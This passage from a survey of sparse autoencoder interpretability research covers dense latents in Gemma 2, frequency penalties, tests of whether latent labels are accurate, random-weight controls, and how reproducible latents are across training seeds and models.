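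A workshop paper by Sun and others, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), adds that the two latents in a pair never fire together, and that dictionaries trained from different random starts recover the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. Sparsity pressure normally favours one set of directions over another, but it has little effect when the signals are nearly always present. A dense latent may therefore be an arbitrary combination of two real signals, and look meaningless even if both are easy to interpret.

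### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues then looked for the signals behind the dense latents, using the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. The kinds of signal they found change with depth.

Many dense latents in the early layers track position. For 5,000 passages, the researchers compared the strength of each latent's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break, and the start of the text. They counted a latent as tracking position if the absolute rank correlation with one of these distances was above 0.4. Latents for position in the sentence or paragraph are most common before layer 10, while those for position in the whole text occur throughout the model. One paragraph latent did not respond to line breaks the researchers inserted artificially, so it seems to track real paragraph boundaries rather than formatting.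 Other early latents distinguish content words, such as nouns and verbs, from words like "the" and "in".

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active for long stretches of text, but their apparent topic changes from one document to the next. In one text, the first latent of an opposite pair in layer 13 fired on children's mental health, and the other fired on mentions of a podcast. In another text, the first fired on a restaurant chain's promotions, and the other fired on financial measures.

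To test whether such latents keep track of the current topic, Sun and colleagues had Gemma continue a text, first normally and then with its activations pushed towards each latent in turn. A second language model judged which latent's earlier passages each continuation resembled more. For this layer-13 pair, 81.5% of the verdicts that changed under the push changed in the intended direction. The verdict was unclear in 3% of cases when the comparison passages came from the same text, but in 70% when they came from other texts. This suggests that the latents work like temporary slots for whatever a document is about, though Sun and colleagues couldn't rule out that they have a single abstract meaning nobody has named.

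The clearest example of a dense latent with a function is in the last layer, layer 25. The unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into a score for each next token, and some directions in the stream barely affect these scores. About 0.4% of the layer's latents have more than a fifth of their encoder weight in the ten directions that affect the scores least. Three-quarters of these latents are dense, and those dense ones make up 40% of the dense latents in the layer's dictionary.

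The large amount that Gemma writes into directions that hardly affect its scores directly still controls its confidence, because Gemma rescales the vector according to its length before computing the scores. Suppose the useful part of the vector has length 3 and the part in an unused direction has length 4. The whole vector has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 leaves the useful part at 0.6. Without the unused part, the useful part would be 1. If the scores of two candidate tokens differ by twice the scaled length of the useful part, the higher-scoring token gets a probability of 77% in the first case and 88% in the second.

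Sun and colleagues found this effect in Gemma. The combined value of one pair of opposite latents closely followed the entropy of the predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy, but much less when they held the rescaling factor fixed. Other latents in the same group had almost no effect on entropy, so their role remains unknown.

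Another 20% of the dense latents at layer 25 (21 latents) raise or lower the scores of many tokens with the same first letter. This count implies that the dictionary has about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of its width. One of the 21 fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. These latents affect the prediction of the next token, whereas the first-letter latents in the absorption experiments respond to the current word.

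The entropy-related and letter groups could together cover about three-fifths of the dense latents in the last layer, if they don't overlap much. Across the whole model, Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents, and the boundaries between their categories depend on cut-offs they chose for illustration. In another category, a pair of latents in each layer reconstructs most of the direction in which activations vary most, but this hardly counts as an explanation because the meaning of that direction is generally unclear.

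The number of dense latents is fairly steady from layer 5 to layer 23 of Gemma 2 2B and rises in the last two layers. The dictionary for Sonnet came from halfway through the model, and the one for GPT-4 came from five-sixths of the way through. If those models resemble Gemma, the final-layer signals for confidence and first letters would be largely absent from both dictionaries.

### What open weights added

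Outsiders could not have run these tests on the closed models, because retraining requires the model's activations, and the entropy experiment requires changing them and then holding one part of the calculation fixed. Anthropic could have done both on its own models, but in its 2024 comparison it only counted the dense latents and read the texts that activate them.

Anthropic discussed dense features again in April 2025, writing that it had often assumed they were noise. It examined the ten densest features in a 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder, a tool that predicts the MLP outputs of several layers at once, trained on a Claude Haiku model. Anthropic found plausible interpretations for six, many of them concerning tokenization or grammar, such as commas, newlines and places where a sentence could end. This supports the finding from open models that at least some dense units are meaningful,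 although the sample is small and the interpretations were only Anthropic's best guesses.

The opposite pairs did not appear. The two features with the most clearly complementary meanings, for likely and unlikely places to end a sentence, had a similarity of only −0.14. This doesn't contradict the results for Gemma, because an autoencoder needs two latents to reconstruct both directions along a line, while a transcoder represents changes that the model makes to its activations, and there is no reason for those changes to come in opposite pairs.

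### Penalizing high frequencies

Before Sun and colleagues published their full study, Smith and colleagues had tried to get rid of dense latents. They added a term to the sparsity penalty that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency p. Up to a constant factor, the penalty becomes

λ Σ pᵢ (1 + pᵢ / p₀)

where p₀ is the frequency at which the new term becomes as large as the old one. With p₀ at 0.1, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens costs only 1.1 times as much as before, but one that fires on 50% costs six times as much.

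They trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The penalty largely eliminated dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. It slightly increased reconstruction error at the same L0, though the results still compared well with TopK and Gated dictionaries. An automatic test measured how well short explanations predict when latents fire. The scores showed no clear pattern when every latent was weighted equally, but the new dictionaries tended to score better than ordinary JumpReLU ones when frequent latents were given more weight.

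These scores don't show whether the penalty improves a dictionary. Smith and colleagues worried that it might just split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. The formula rewards such splitting. With p₀ at 0.1, one latent that fires on half of all tokens incurs a penalty of 3λ, while ten latents that each fire on a tenth of those tokens incur 0.75λ in total. Smith and colleagues suspected that Gated dictionaries might avoid dense latents in the same way. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, their write-up of the experiment, objected that dense latents might span a real dense subspace. Splitting them could then raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from what the model represents.

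The results from Sun and colleagues strengthen this objection, at least for the signals they identified. A latent that tracks position in the text can be expected to fire often, and splitting it up would hide a simple signal. Most dense latents remain unexplained, and for those the penalty might still remove mostly noise.

Google DeepMind nevertheless used a modified version of this frequency penalty in Gemma Scope 2 to supplement the main penalty on L0. The slight rise in error measured on Gemma 2 9B may not carry over, since the newer dictionaries differ in other ways, including their Matryoshka training. The penalty also makes these dictionaries poorly suited to finding dense signals in Gemma 3. If a dictionary contains few dense latents, the model may lack such signals, or training may have split them up. Repeating the retraining test on Gemma 3 would require training new dictionaries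 without the penalty, which is possible because the model's weights are open.

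## Whether latents mean what their labels say

Dense latents are unusually hard to label, but any latent's label is only a hypothesis about what makes it fire. People or language models usually write the label after reading the passages that activate the latent most. Templeton and colleagues tested how well such labels fit in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers have since run further tests on open models, including one on untrained models.

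### The evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues began with four latents whose meaning seemed clear: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each latent, Claude 3 Opus read examples of roughly 1,000 activations and rated how well the label matched the text, from 0 (irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (cleanly identifies the activating text). The strongest activations all matched their labels well, and weaker ones less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

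Templeton and colleagues chose these four latents because they were easy to interpret, so they are not typical. For a fairer sample, they compared 100 random latents with 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each latent or neuron, then used it to predict activations on new text. By this measure, the latents were significantly more interpretable on average. They also scored better on the 0-to-3 scale.

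The latents were not just copies of neurons either. Templeton and colleagues took a random subset of latents from the 1-million-latent dictionary and compared each one with every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of these latents, the most closely correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so it accounted for at most 9% of the variation in the latent's activity.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested a few labels much more thoroughly than the rest. One latent fires on a variable misspelled "rihgt" in a Python program but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fires on similar bugs in two other programming languages, on division by zero, and on invalid input to a function. "Errors in code" is therefore a better label than "spelling mistakes", though both fit the Python example. Distinguishing them required passages written for that purpose.

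### How automatic scoring works

Nobody can examine millions of latents this closely, so researchers automate the work. One language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a label. Another model, or the same one, then receives only the label and some new passages and predicts where the latent activates. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the label's score.

The prediction task has three common versions. In simulation, which Steven Bills and others at OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023, the model predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In detection, the model picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the model judges whether these are the ones that activate the latent.

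Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. EleutherAI, a group that develops open models and tools, estimated that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300 using Llama 3.1, or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. EleutherAI also found that explanations written by language models were similar to those written by people.

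A high score doesn't show that a label is precise. Suppose a latent fires only on the Golden Gate Bridge, but its label is "San Francisco". A typical test uses ten passages that activate the latent and ten random ones that don't. If one random passage in 1,000 mentions San Francisco, there is only about a 1% chance that any of the ten random ones does. So the label will nearly always get a perfect score, even though it is far too broad.

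The scores are also too imprecise to distinguish similar dictionaries. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one Gemma Scope dictionary of 65K latents five times, with a different random sample each time. The scores averaged 0.839, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and two single scores had to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. He then trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary from three random starts each. The variant affected the interpretability score less than the random start and the stage of training did.

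### Scores in open models

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports scores on such tests for 100 random neurons in each of several models. Three ordinary transformers of different widths scored between 0.565 and 0.667, where guessing would score 0.5. These scores are well below the 0.839 for Gemma Scope's latents. The models and the sampling differ, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide, but its direction agrees with Anthropic's result for Sonnet. Neurons scored 0.866 in a model trained to have only a few active at a time. Sparsity therefore seems to make units easier to label, whether it comes from a dictionary or from the model's own training.

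For Llama Scope, He and colleagues took 128 random latents from each of six dictionaries, a TopK and a plain ReLU version for each of three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For each latent, GPT-4o read the 20 passages that activate it most, described them, and scored the latent from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). Scores did not differ significantly between the two types of dictionary.

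He and colleagues also checked some of the latents by hand and found that about 10% were uninterpretable. The other 90% may not all have clear meanings, because the manual check did not separate scores of 2 from scores of 5. The researchers found the levels hard to tell apart, and a 2 means only a broad theme without much structure. The test also used only the strongest activations, where Sonnet's labels fit best, and did not require GPT-4o to predict anything about new text.

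Google DeepMind ran a human test and an automatic test on Gemma 2 9B, using JumpReLU, TopK and Gated dictionaries of about 131,000 latents at three layers. Human raters found latents from all three types similarly interpretable. Activations simulated from a language model's explanations also matched the real ones about equally well for each type. Together with the Llama result for plain ReLU, this suggests that Sonnet's older type of dictionary did not make its latents much harder or easier to label than those in the open collections. The scores are coarse, though, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

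### Latents that miss their own concept

Templeton and colleagues' ratings measure specificity, their term for whether the concept is present when the latent fires. Sensitivity is whether the latent fires when the concept is present. If 1,000 passages mention San Francisco and a latent fires on 300 of them and on nothing else, its specificity is 100% but its sensitivity is 30%. Specificity here is the same measure as precision in the first-letter tests, and sensitivity is the same as recall.

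Templeton and colleagues reported that sensitivity was harder to measure. It is difficult to generate text about a concept without biasing the sample. A latent may also represent something narrower than its label, in which case it can fail to fire on text that fits the label because the label is too broad. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

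Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without using their labels. They collected 15 short passages that activate a latent and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts like them. A latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. In early trials, the prompt also included an automatically generated description of the latent, but this made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because the descriptions were often too general. The "San Francisco" example shows how an overly general description could still have scored well.

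They first applied the method to a Gemma Scope dictionary with 1 million latents, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they tested had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. Interpretability and sensitivity were only weakly correlated (0.24).

To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written texts that expressed the intended concept, people compared individual texts with passages that activate a latent, without knowing where each text came from. Of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent, they judged 79% to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated.

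Sensitivity also falls as dictionaries get wider. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65K latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with 1 million, so the average latent in the wider dictionaries missed about twice as many texts. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of smaller dictionary trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, even the Matryoshka type, which is designed to reduce the problems of large dictionaries. Feature absorption is one known cause of these misses, but the method detects them whatever the cause.

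These averages leave out many latents. Tian and colleagues included a latent only if they found 15 examples of it in 2 million tokens and at least 90% of the examples still activated it once shortened. About half of the latents in the 65K dictionaries passed both filters, and about a fifth of those in the 1M dictionaries did. The selection favours common latents that need little context and differs between the widths being compared, although the trend remained after the researchers controlled for firing frequency.

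The test is also lenient, because the generated texts imitate passages on which the latent already fires and so may never include a kind of case that it always misses. For instance, the Gemma latent for words starting with S does not fire on "short", so "short" would not be among its examples, and a model imitating them might not use it. A test based on everything the label covers could give considerably lower figures.

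Both measures also assume that the dictionary has a latent for the concept. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raised this as a separate problem. Its writer searched Sonnet's 34M dictionary for 22 safety-related latents from the 1M dictionary and found related versions of only 7. This was one reader's count, and splitting could have made some of the other 15 hard to recognize.

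### Dictionaries trained on random transformers

A label with perfect specificity and sensitivity may still describe the text rather than anything the model has learned. A latent that fires on every occurrence of "watermelon" and nothing else would pass every test above, but a word list could identify the same occurrences.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how far this could explain the scores by training dictionaries on models with random weights. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Outsiders cannot run this control on Claude or GPT-4. The comparison had five versions of each model:

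| Version | Token embeddings (the vectors for incoming tokens) | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Fully randomized | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Partly randomized | Trained | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Before training | Pythia's starting values | Pythia's starting values |
| Noise control | A new random vector at every occurrence | Trained |

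Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each dictionary and then did the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained version had a clearer advantage in small models such as Pythia-70M. This agrees with Anthropic's one-layer report, in which a trained transformer scored better than a random one.

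Most dictionaries in the experiment were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with 4 billion or more for Gemma Scope, so more training might have improved the ones for the trained models. But Heap and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a billion tokens and got similar results.

The high scores for random models are less strange than they sound, because the text going in already has structure. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few concept directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

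Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged and only the directions differ, so a dictionary trained on the output can recover the same sparse concepts as one trained on the input. Real transformer layers are not simple multiplications, but Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks with a nonlinear step. The outputs still had sparse structure, sometimes more than the inputs did. The noise control removes this structure from the input, because "watermelon" no longer has a consistent vector for a dictionary to find.

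If this explanation is right, the latents of random models should mostly detect individual tokens. Heap and colleagues tested this by using entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, the average entropy rose with depth, as it should if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Entropy is only a crude measure of abstractness, but it showed a difference between trained and random models that the interpretability scores did not.

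Some readers took the paper's first version, released in early 2025 under a title about sparse autoencoders interpreting random transformers, as a refutation of the whole method. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that all three random-model latents shown in the appendix responded to single tokens. The commenter called the paper a valid contribution but, citing Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, said that the scoring pipeline partly explained the result. The revised version appeared at ICLR in 2026 with a title about the metrics instead, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Heap and colleagues state that they do not claim dictionaries fail to capture what trained models learn.

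The control shows that a high average score does not establish that a dictionary has found learned computation. In the comparison between Sonnet's latents and neurons, the latents may have scored higher partly because many of them detect single tokens, which are easy to describe. Without a random version of Sonnet, it is unclear how much this contributed. Single-token detection is much less likely to explain the code-error latent, which fires on "rihgt" in a program but not in English directions, and so must depend on context as well as the token. The control therefore casts less doubt on tests of individual latents like this one than on average scores.

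### Random directions in trained models

A related control keeps the trained model but randomizes part of the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of such dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The first kept the decoder directions fixed at random values, and the second did the same with the encoder directions. The third let the decoder directions change during training but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

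The interpretability score was 0.87 for these baselines and 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. By Chanin's estimate, the 0.03 gap is probably larger than sampling noise alone would produce, but it is small given that the baselines are partly random. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not enough to confirm that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

The third version is less random than the 0.8 limit makes it seem. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. If r is a random starting direction and t is a concept direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, then the direction 0.8r + 0.6t meets the limit exactly and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the concept. Training can therefore tilt each latent a long way towards a real concept while keeping it "near"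 its random start.

A fixed decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn which text activates each latent, and the interpretability test depends only on when latents fire. Fixing the encoder instead is a stricter control, because training can then adjust only the decoder and the threshold for firing. But the activations still come from a trained language model, which may represent related passages similarly, so a high threshold along a random direction could pick out a group of them.

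## Universality across training runs and across models

Partly random dictionaries can score almost as well on interpretability as fully trained ones, so a clear label is weak evidence that a latent captures something the model represents. Recurrence is a different kind of evidence, because if a model represents a concept as a direction, a second dictionary trained on that model should learn it too, and a similar model may have a counterpart. Universality is the idea that different models learn corresponding features. Anthropic reported evidence for this in 2023, and tests on open models have since supported part of the claim.

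### The comparison of two one-layer models

Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer with the same architecture and on the same text but with a different random seed, the number that determines a training run's random choices. They then trained a dictionary, B/1, on the second transformer, using the same settings as for their main dictionary, A/1. For each latent in A/1, they found the highest correlation between its activations and those of any latent in B/1. The median was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they applied the same procedure to neurons.

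Two latents that fire on the same tokens could still affect the model's output differently, so Bricken and colleagues also compared how latents change the scores of possible next tokens. These effects agreed much less than the activations did. The two latents for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the scores correlated at only 0.23. Another pair fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Its activations correlated at 0.98, but its effects correlated negatively. Both latents strongly promote the full stop that comes next in such citations, and their effects on all other tokens are small and look like noise. When Bricken and colleagues counted only the effect on the token that actually came next, latents with similar activations usually had similar effects. They concluded that activation correlation was a good enough measure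 for their one-layer models.

They called the result "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for", since the models differed only in their random seeds. As evidence of deeper universality, they cited similar units from earlier work, such as neurons for base64, hexadecimal numbers and capitalized text in other one-layer models. They recognized these similarities by eye, so there is no score to compare with chance.

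Bricken and colleagues suggested that some latents lacked a good match because the dictionaries had split the same concept differently or the transformers had learned different features. Their experiment couldn't distinguish these explanations because it changed both the transformer and the dictionary. Later work has separately examined whether two dictionaries trained on the same model learn the same latents (seed stability), whether individual latents correspond across models, and whether latents are arranged in the same way across models.

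### How the matching rule changes the score

The latents in a dictionary have no meaningful order, so researchers must match latents across two dictionaries before comparing them. Many-to-one matching, which Bricken and colleagues used, pairs each latent in the first dictionary with its most similar latent in the second, even if other latents have the same partner. One-to-one matching allows each latent only one partner and chooses the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm.

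In this invented example, dictionary A has three narrow latents about France, and dictionary B has a single broad one. The entries are cosine similarities, and a pair counts as a match at 0.7 or above.

| | B1: France | B2: commas | B3: chess | B4: tides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: Paris | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A2: French food | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A3: French politics | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
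| A4: commas | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

With many-to-one matching, A1, A2 and A3 all pair with B1, and A4 pairs with B2. All four latents in A have a match, with an average similarity of 0.805. With one-to-one matching, only A1 can pair with B1. The French food latent has to pair with the chess latent, and the French politics latent with the tides latent, so the share of latents with a match drops to 50% and the average similarity to 0.49.

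Many-to-one matching can also give a different score in the other direction. Nothing in A is similar to B's latents for chess and tides, so only half of B's latents have a match. A high many-to-one score therefore means that the second dictionary has something close to each latent in the first, not that the two dictionaries contain the same latents.

### Two dictionaries of one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated the effect of the dictionary's random seed. They trained two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. The dictionaries saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

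Paulo and Belrose matched latents one-to-one twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents met this strict rule. An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, reported 53% for what appears to be the same setup and rule, so a difference of ten points between two such figures may mean little.

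When Paulo and Belrose switched from one-to-one to many-to-one matching, the shared fraction hardly changed, because most latents were already paired with their nearest neighbour. One-to-one matching therefore doesn't explain why the fraction is low. The example above exaggerates the problem, which seems small when two dictionaries have the same width and training recipe.

Wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared between dictionaries with 131K latents. Llama 3 8B is also a larger model than Pythia-160M, but the shared fraction fell with width on Pythia-160M as well. EleutherAI also tried a looser rule on Pythia, which counts a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings pair it with the same latent, however dissimilar the two are. At 131K latents, more than 30% of latents still failed this test.

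Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries with 32,768 latents. About 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the others, only about 1% would have remained unmatched. Latents therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are, and training a few more dictionaries won't produce counterparts for the least reproducible ones.

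Unmatched latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 on the detection test. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to fire on characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second dictionary would probably not have found a latent for these citations.

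EleutherAI's post suggested absorption as a cause of the differences between runs, since each run might absorb a general latent into different specific ones. Paulo and Belrose later argued against this as the main explanation. Absorption gets worse when fewer latents are active and when training lasts longer, but agreement between seeds improved under both conditions. They instead attribute the differences to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve), so different starting weights lead to different optima.

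### Why the type of dictionary matters

The 42% figure seems to conflict with Leask and colleagues' finding that 94% of latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries had a match at equal width. Those dictionaries were narrower and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap for ReLU and Gated dictionaries than for TopK on GPT-2. In the conference version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2026) suggest that TopK worsens the problem of local optima because a tiny change in a latent's value can abruptly remove it from the k largest.

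Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this on a larger scale by training 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the dictionaries were narrower and came from a different model and position, and latents had to match only in the decoder.

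Most latents reappeared either in almost every dictionary or in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table gives some of their results for different types of dictionary.

| Type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
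| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU dictionaries are the most stable but reconstruct the activations worst. Some of their stability may come from leaving out the parts of the activations that are hard to divide consistently. But worse reconstruction can't account for every difference in stability, because JumpReLU explains as much variance as TopK with k = 80 yet has only about a third as many unstable latents.

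Anthropic trained its dictionaries for both the one-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet using ReLU with an L1 penalty. The low agreement between TopK dictionaries therefore doesn't contradict the 2023 result, and Sonnet's latents could be more reproducible than those of a TopK dictionary of the same width. But Sonnet's dictionaries are far wider than any in these tests, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls with width.

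Gemma Scope can't be used to test whether open JumpReLU dictionaries trained from different seeds learn the same features. The DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose warn that the shared seed could have contributed to the matching latents that an earlier study found in adjacent layers of Gemma 2. Gemma Scope 2 includes repeat runs from different seeds, which make a direct test possible.

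### More training data

More training makes dictionaries agree more, up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the unstable fraction fell early in training, then levelled off, and was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Training on much less data has a larger effect. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. With BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of for each token, only 2% of latents were shared at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million, by Paulo and Belrose's rule. With ReLU, the shared fraction rose from 28% to 47%. At 25 or 50 million tokens, the dictionaries already preserved Gemma's predictions almost as well as the reference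 did. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary's latents are reproducible.

The looser rule, which only requires the encoder and decoder matchings to give a latent the same partner, produced far higher figures. For BatchTopK, the figure rose from 67% to 83%. Latents paired this way don't necessarily have similar meanings. One latent for medical words, especially about cancer and research, was paired with a latent in the reference dictionary that fires on mathematical expressions and code.

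Ghosh and colleagues' experiment also doesn't measure seed stability, because it varies the amount of data. The dictionaries may even have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs the paper gives as examples, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries. With more than 16,000 latents, this would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. If they did start from the same weights, the looser rule partly detects similarity left over from those weights.

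### What the unstable latents represent

An unstable latent could be noise, or it could belong to one of several equally good ways to divide up something real. Suppose a model uses a plane within its activation space, with activations spread evenly in every direction. One dictionary might cover the plane with latents at 0°, 120° and 240°. It needs three latents because their values can't be negative, but any point needs at most two of them. Another dictionary might cover the same plane with latents at 60°, 180° and 300°, and do equally well on reconstruction and sparsity. Each latent is 60° from the nearest latent in the other dictionary, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no pair counts as a match at a threshold of 0.7.

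Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that unstable latents are concentrated in particular regions of GPT-2's activation space. The unstable latents in a dictionary occupy fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, about 59% to 65% of the total compared with 80%. The main directions of the unstable group in one dictionary also capture the unstable group in another almost as well as that group's own main directions do. This overlap is weak evidence on its own, because even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. Stronger evidence comes from a simple classifier that learned to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions in one dictionary and worked about equally well on dictionaries from other seeds.

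To show that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, they built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known concepts. Eighty concepts had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained on this data recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly. Those 20 concepts were real and distinct, so a latent can be unstable even when the model has definite concepts in that region. The dictionary may just be unable to identify them.

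This resembles the seed dependence of Gemma's dense latents, but most of GPT-2's unstable latents fire rarely. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and respond more often to word fragments, capitalization and punctuation. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing stable latents hurt reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones fire.

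Checking stability can also reveal a problem that interpretability scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still had high-scoring explanations, as in Heap and colleagues' experiment. But few latents were stable, and this held over a wide range of similarity thresholds. A latent that recurs between seeds is therefore more likely to represent something GPT-2 has learned, though recurrence can't prove it.

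### Making dictionaries more stable

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary from several ordinary ones. They pooled all the latents, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as a normal TopK dictionary and performed competitively on a standard set of benchmarks. However, the method requires training several dictionaries to get one. The further training also made some of the selected latents less stable, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

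Several other groups have changed how dictionaries are trained, and Gerasimov and colleagues summarize their methods. Thomas Fel and others tie each latent to patterns in the data. Seonglae Cho and others train the dictionary on text the language model generated, because outside text may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Sophie Wang and others use nested groups of latents, similar to those in Matryoshka dictionaries.

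Higher stability isn't always an improvement. Two runs with the same seed and the same data would agree perfectly, whether or not the latents captured anything in the model. A method that strongly constrains its latents could also return the same mistaken dictionary every time. This is less of a concern for the pooled dictionary, because its latents first had to recur in dictionaries trained without that constraint.

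### Corresponding latents in a transformer and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared individual latents across models that differ much more than Anthropic's did. They paired Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. Both models were trained on The Pile and split text into the same tokens, so their activations can be compared token by token.

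Wang and colleagues trained ReLU dictionaries with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24 layers. They ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they found the Mamba latent with the highest activation correlation, in any layer. This is the 2023 method, which allows many-to-one matches.

The highest of many correlations tends to be well above zero even when no latents truly match, and each Pythia latent had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search with random dictionaries that had the same number of latents and the same sparsity. To see how much disagreement comes from sources other than the difference in architecture, they also compared the original dictionaries with new ones trained on the same Pythia model, and with dictionaries from a Pythia model trained from a different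 seed.

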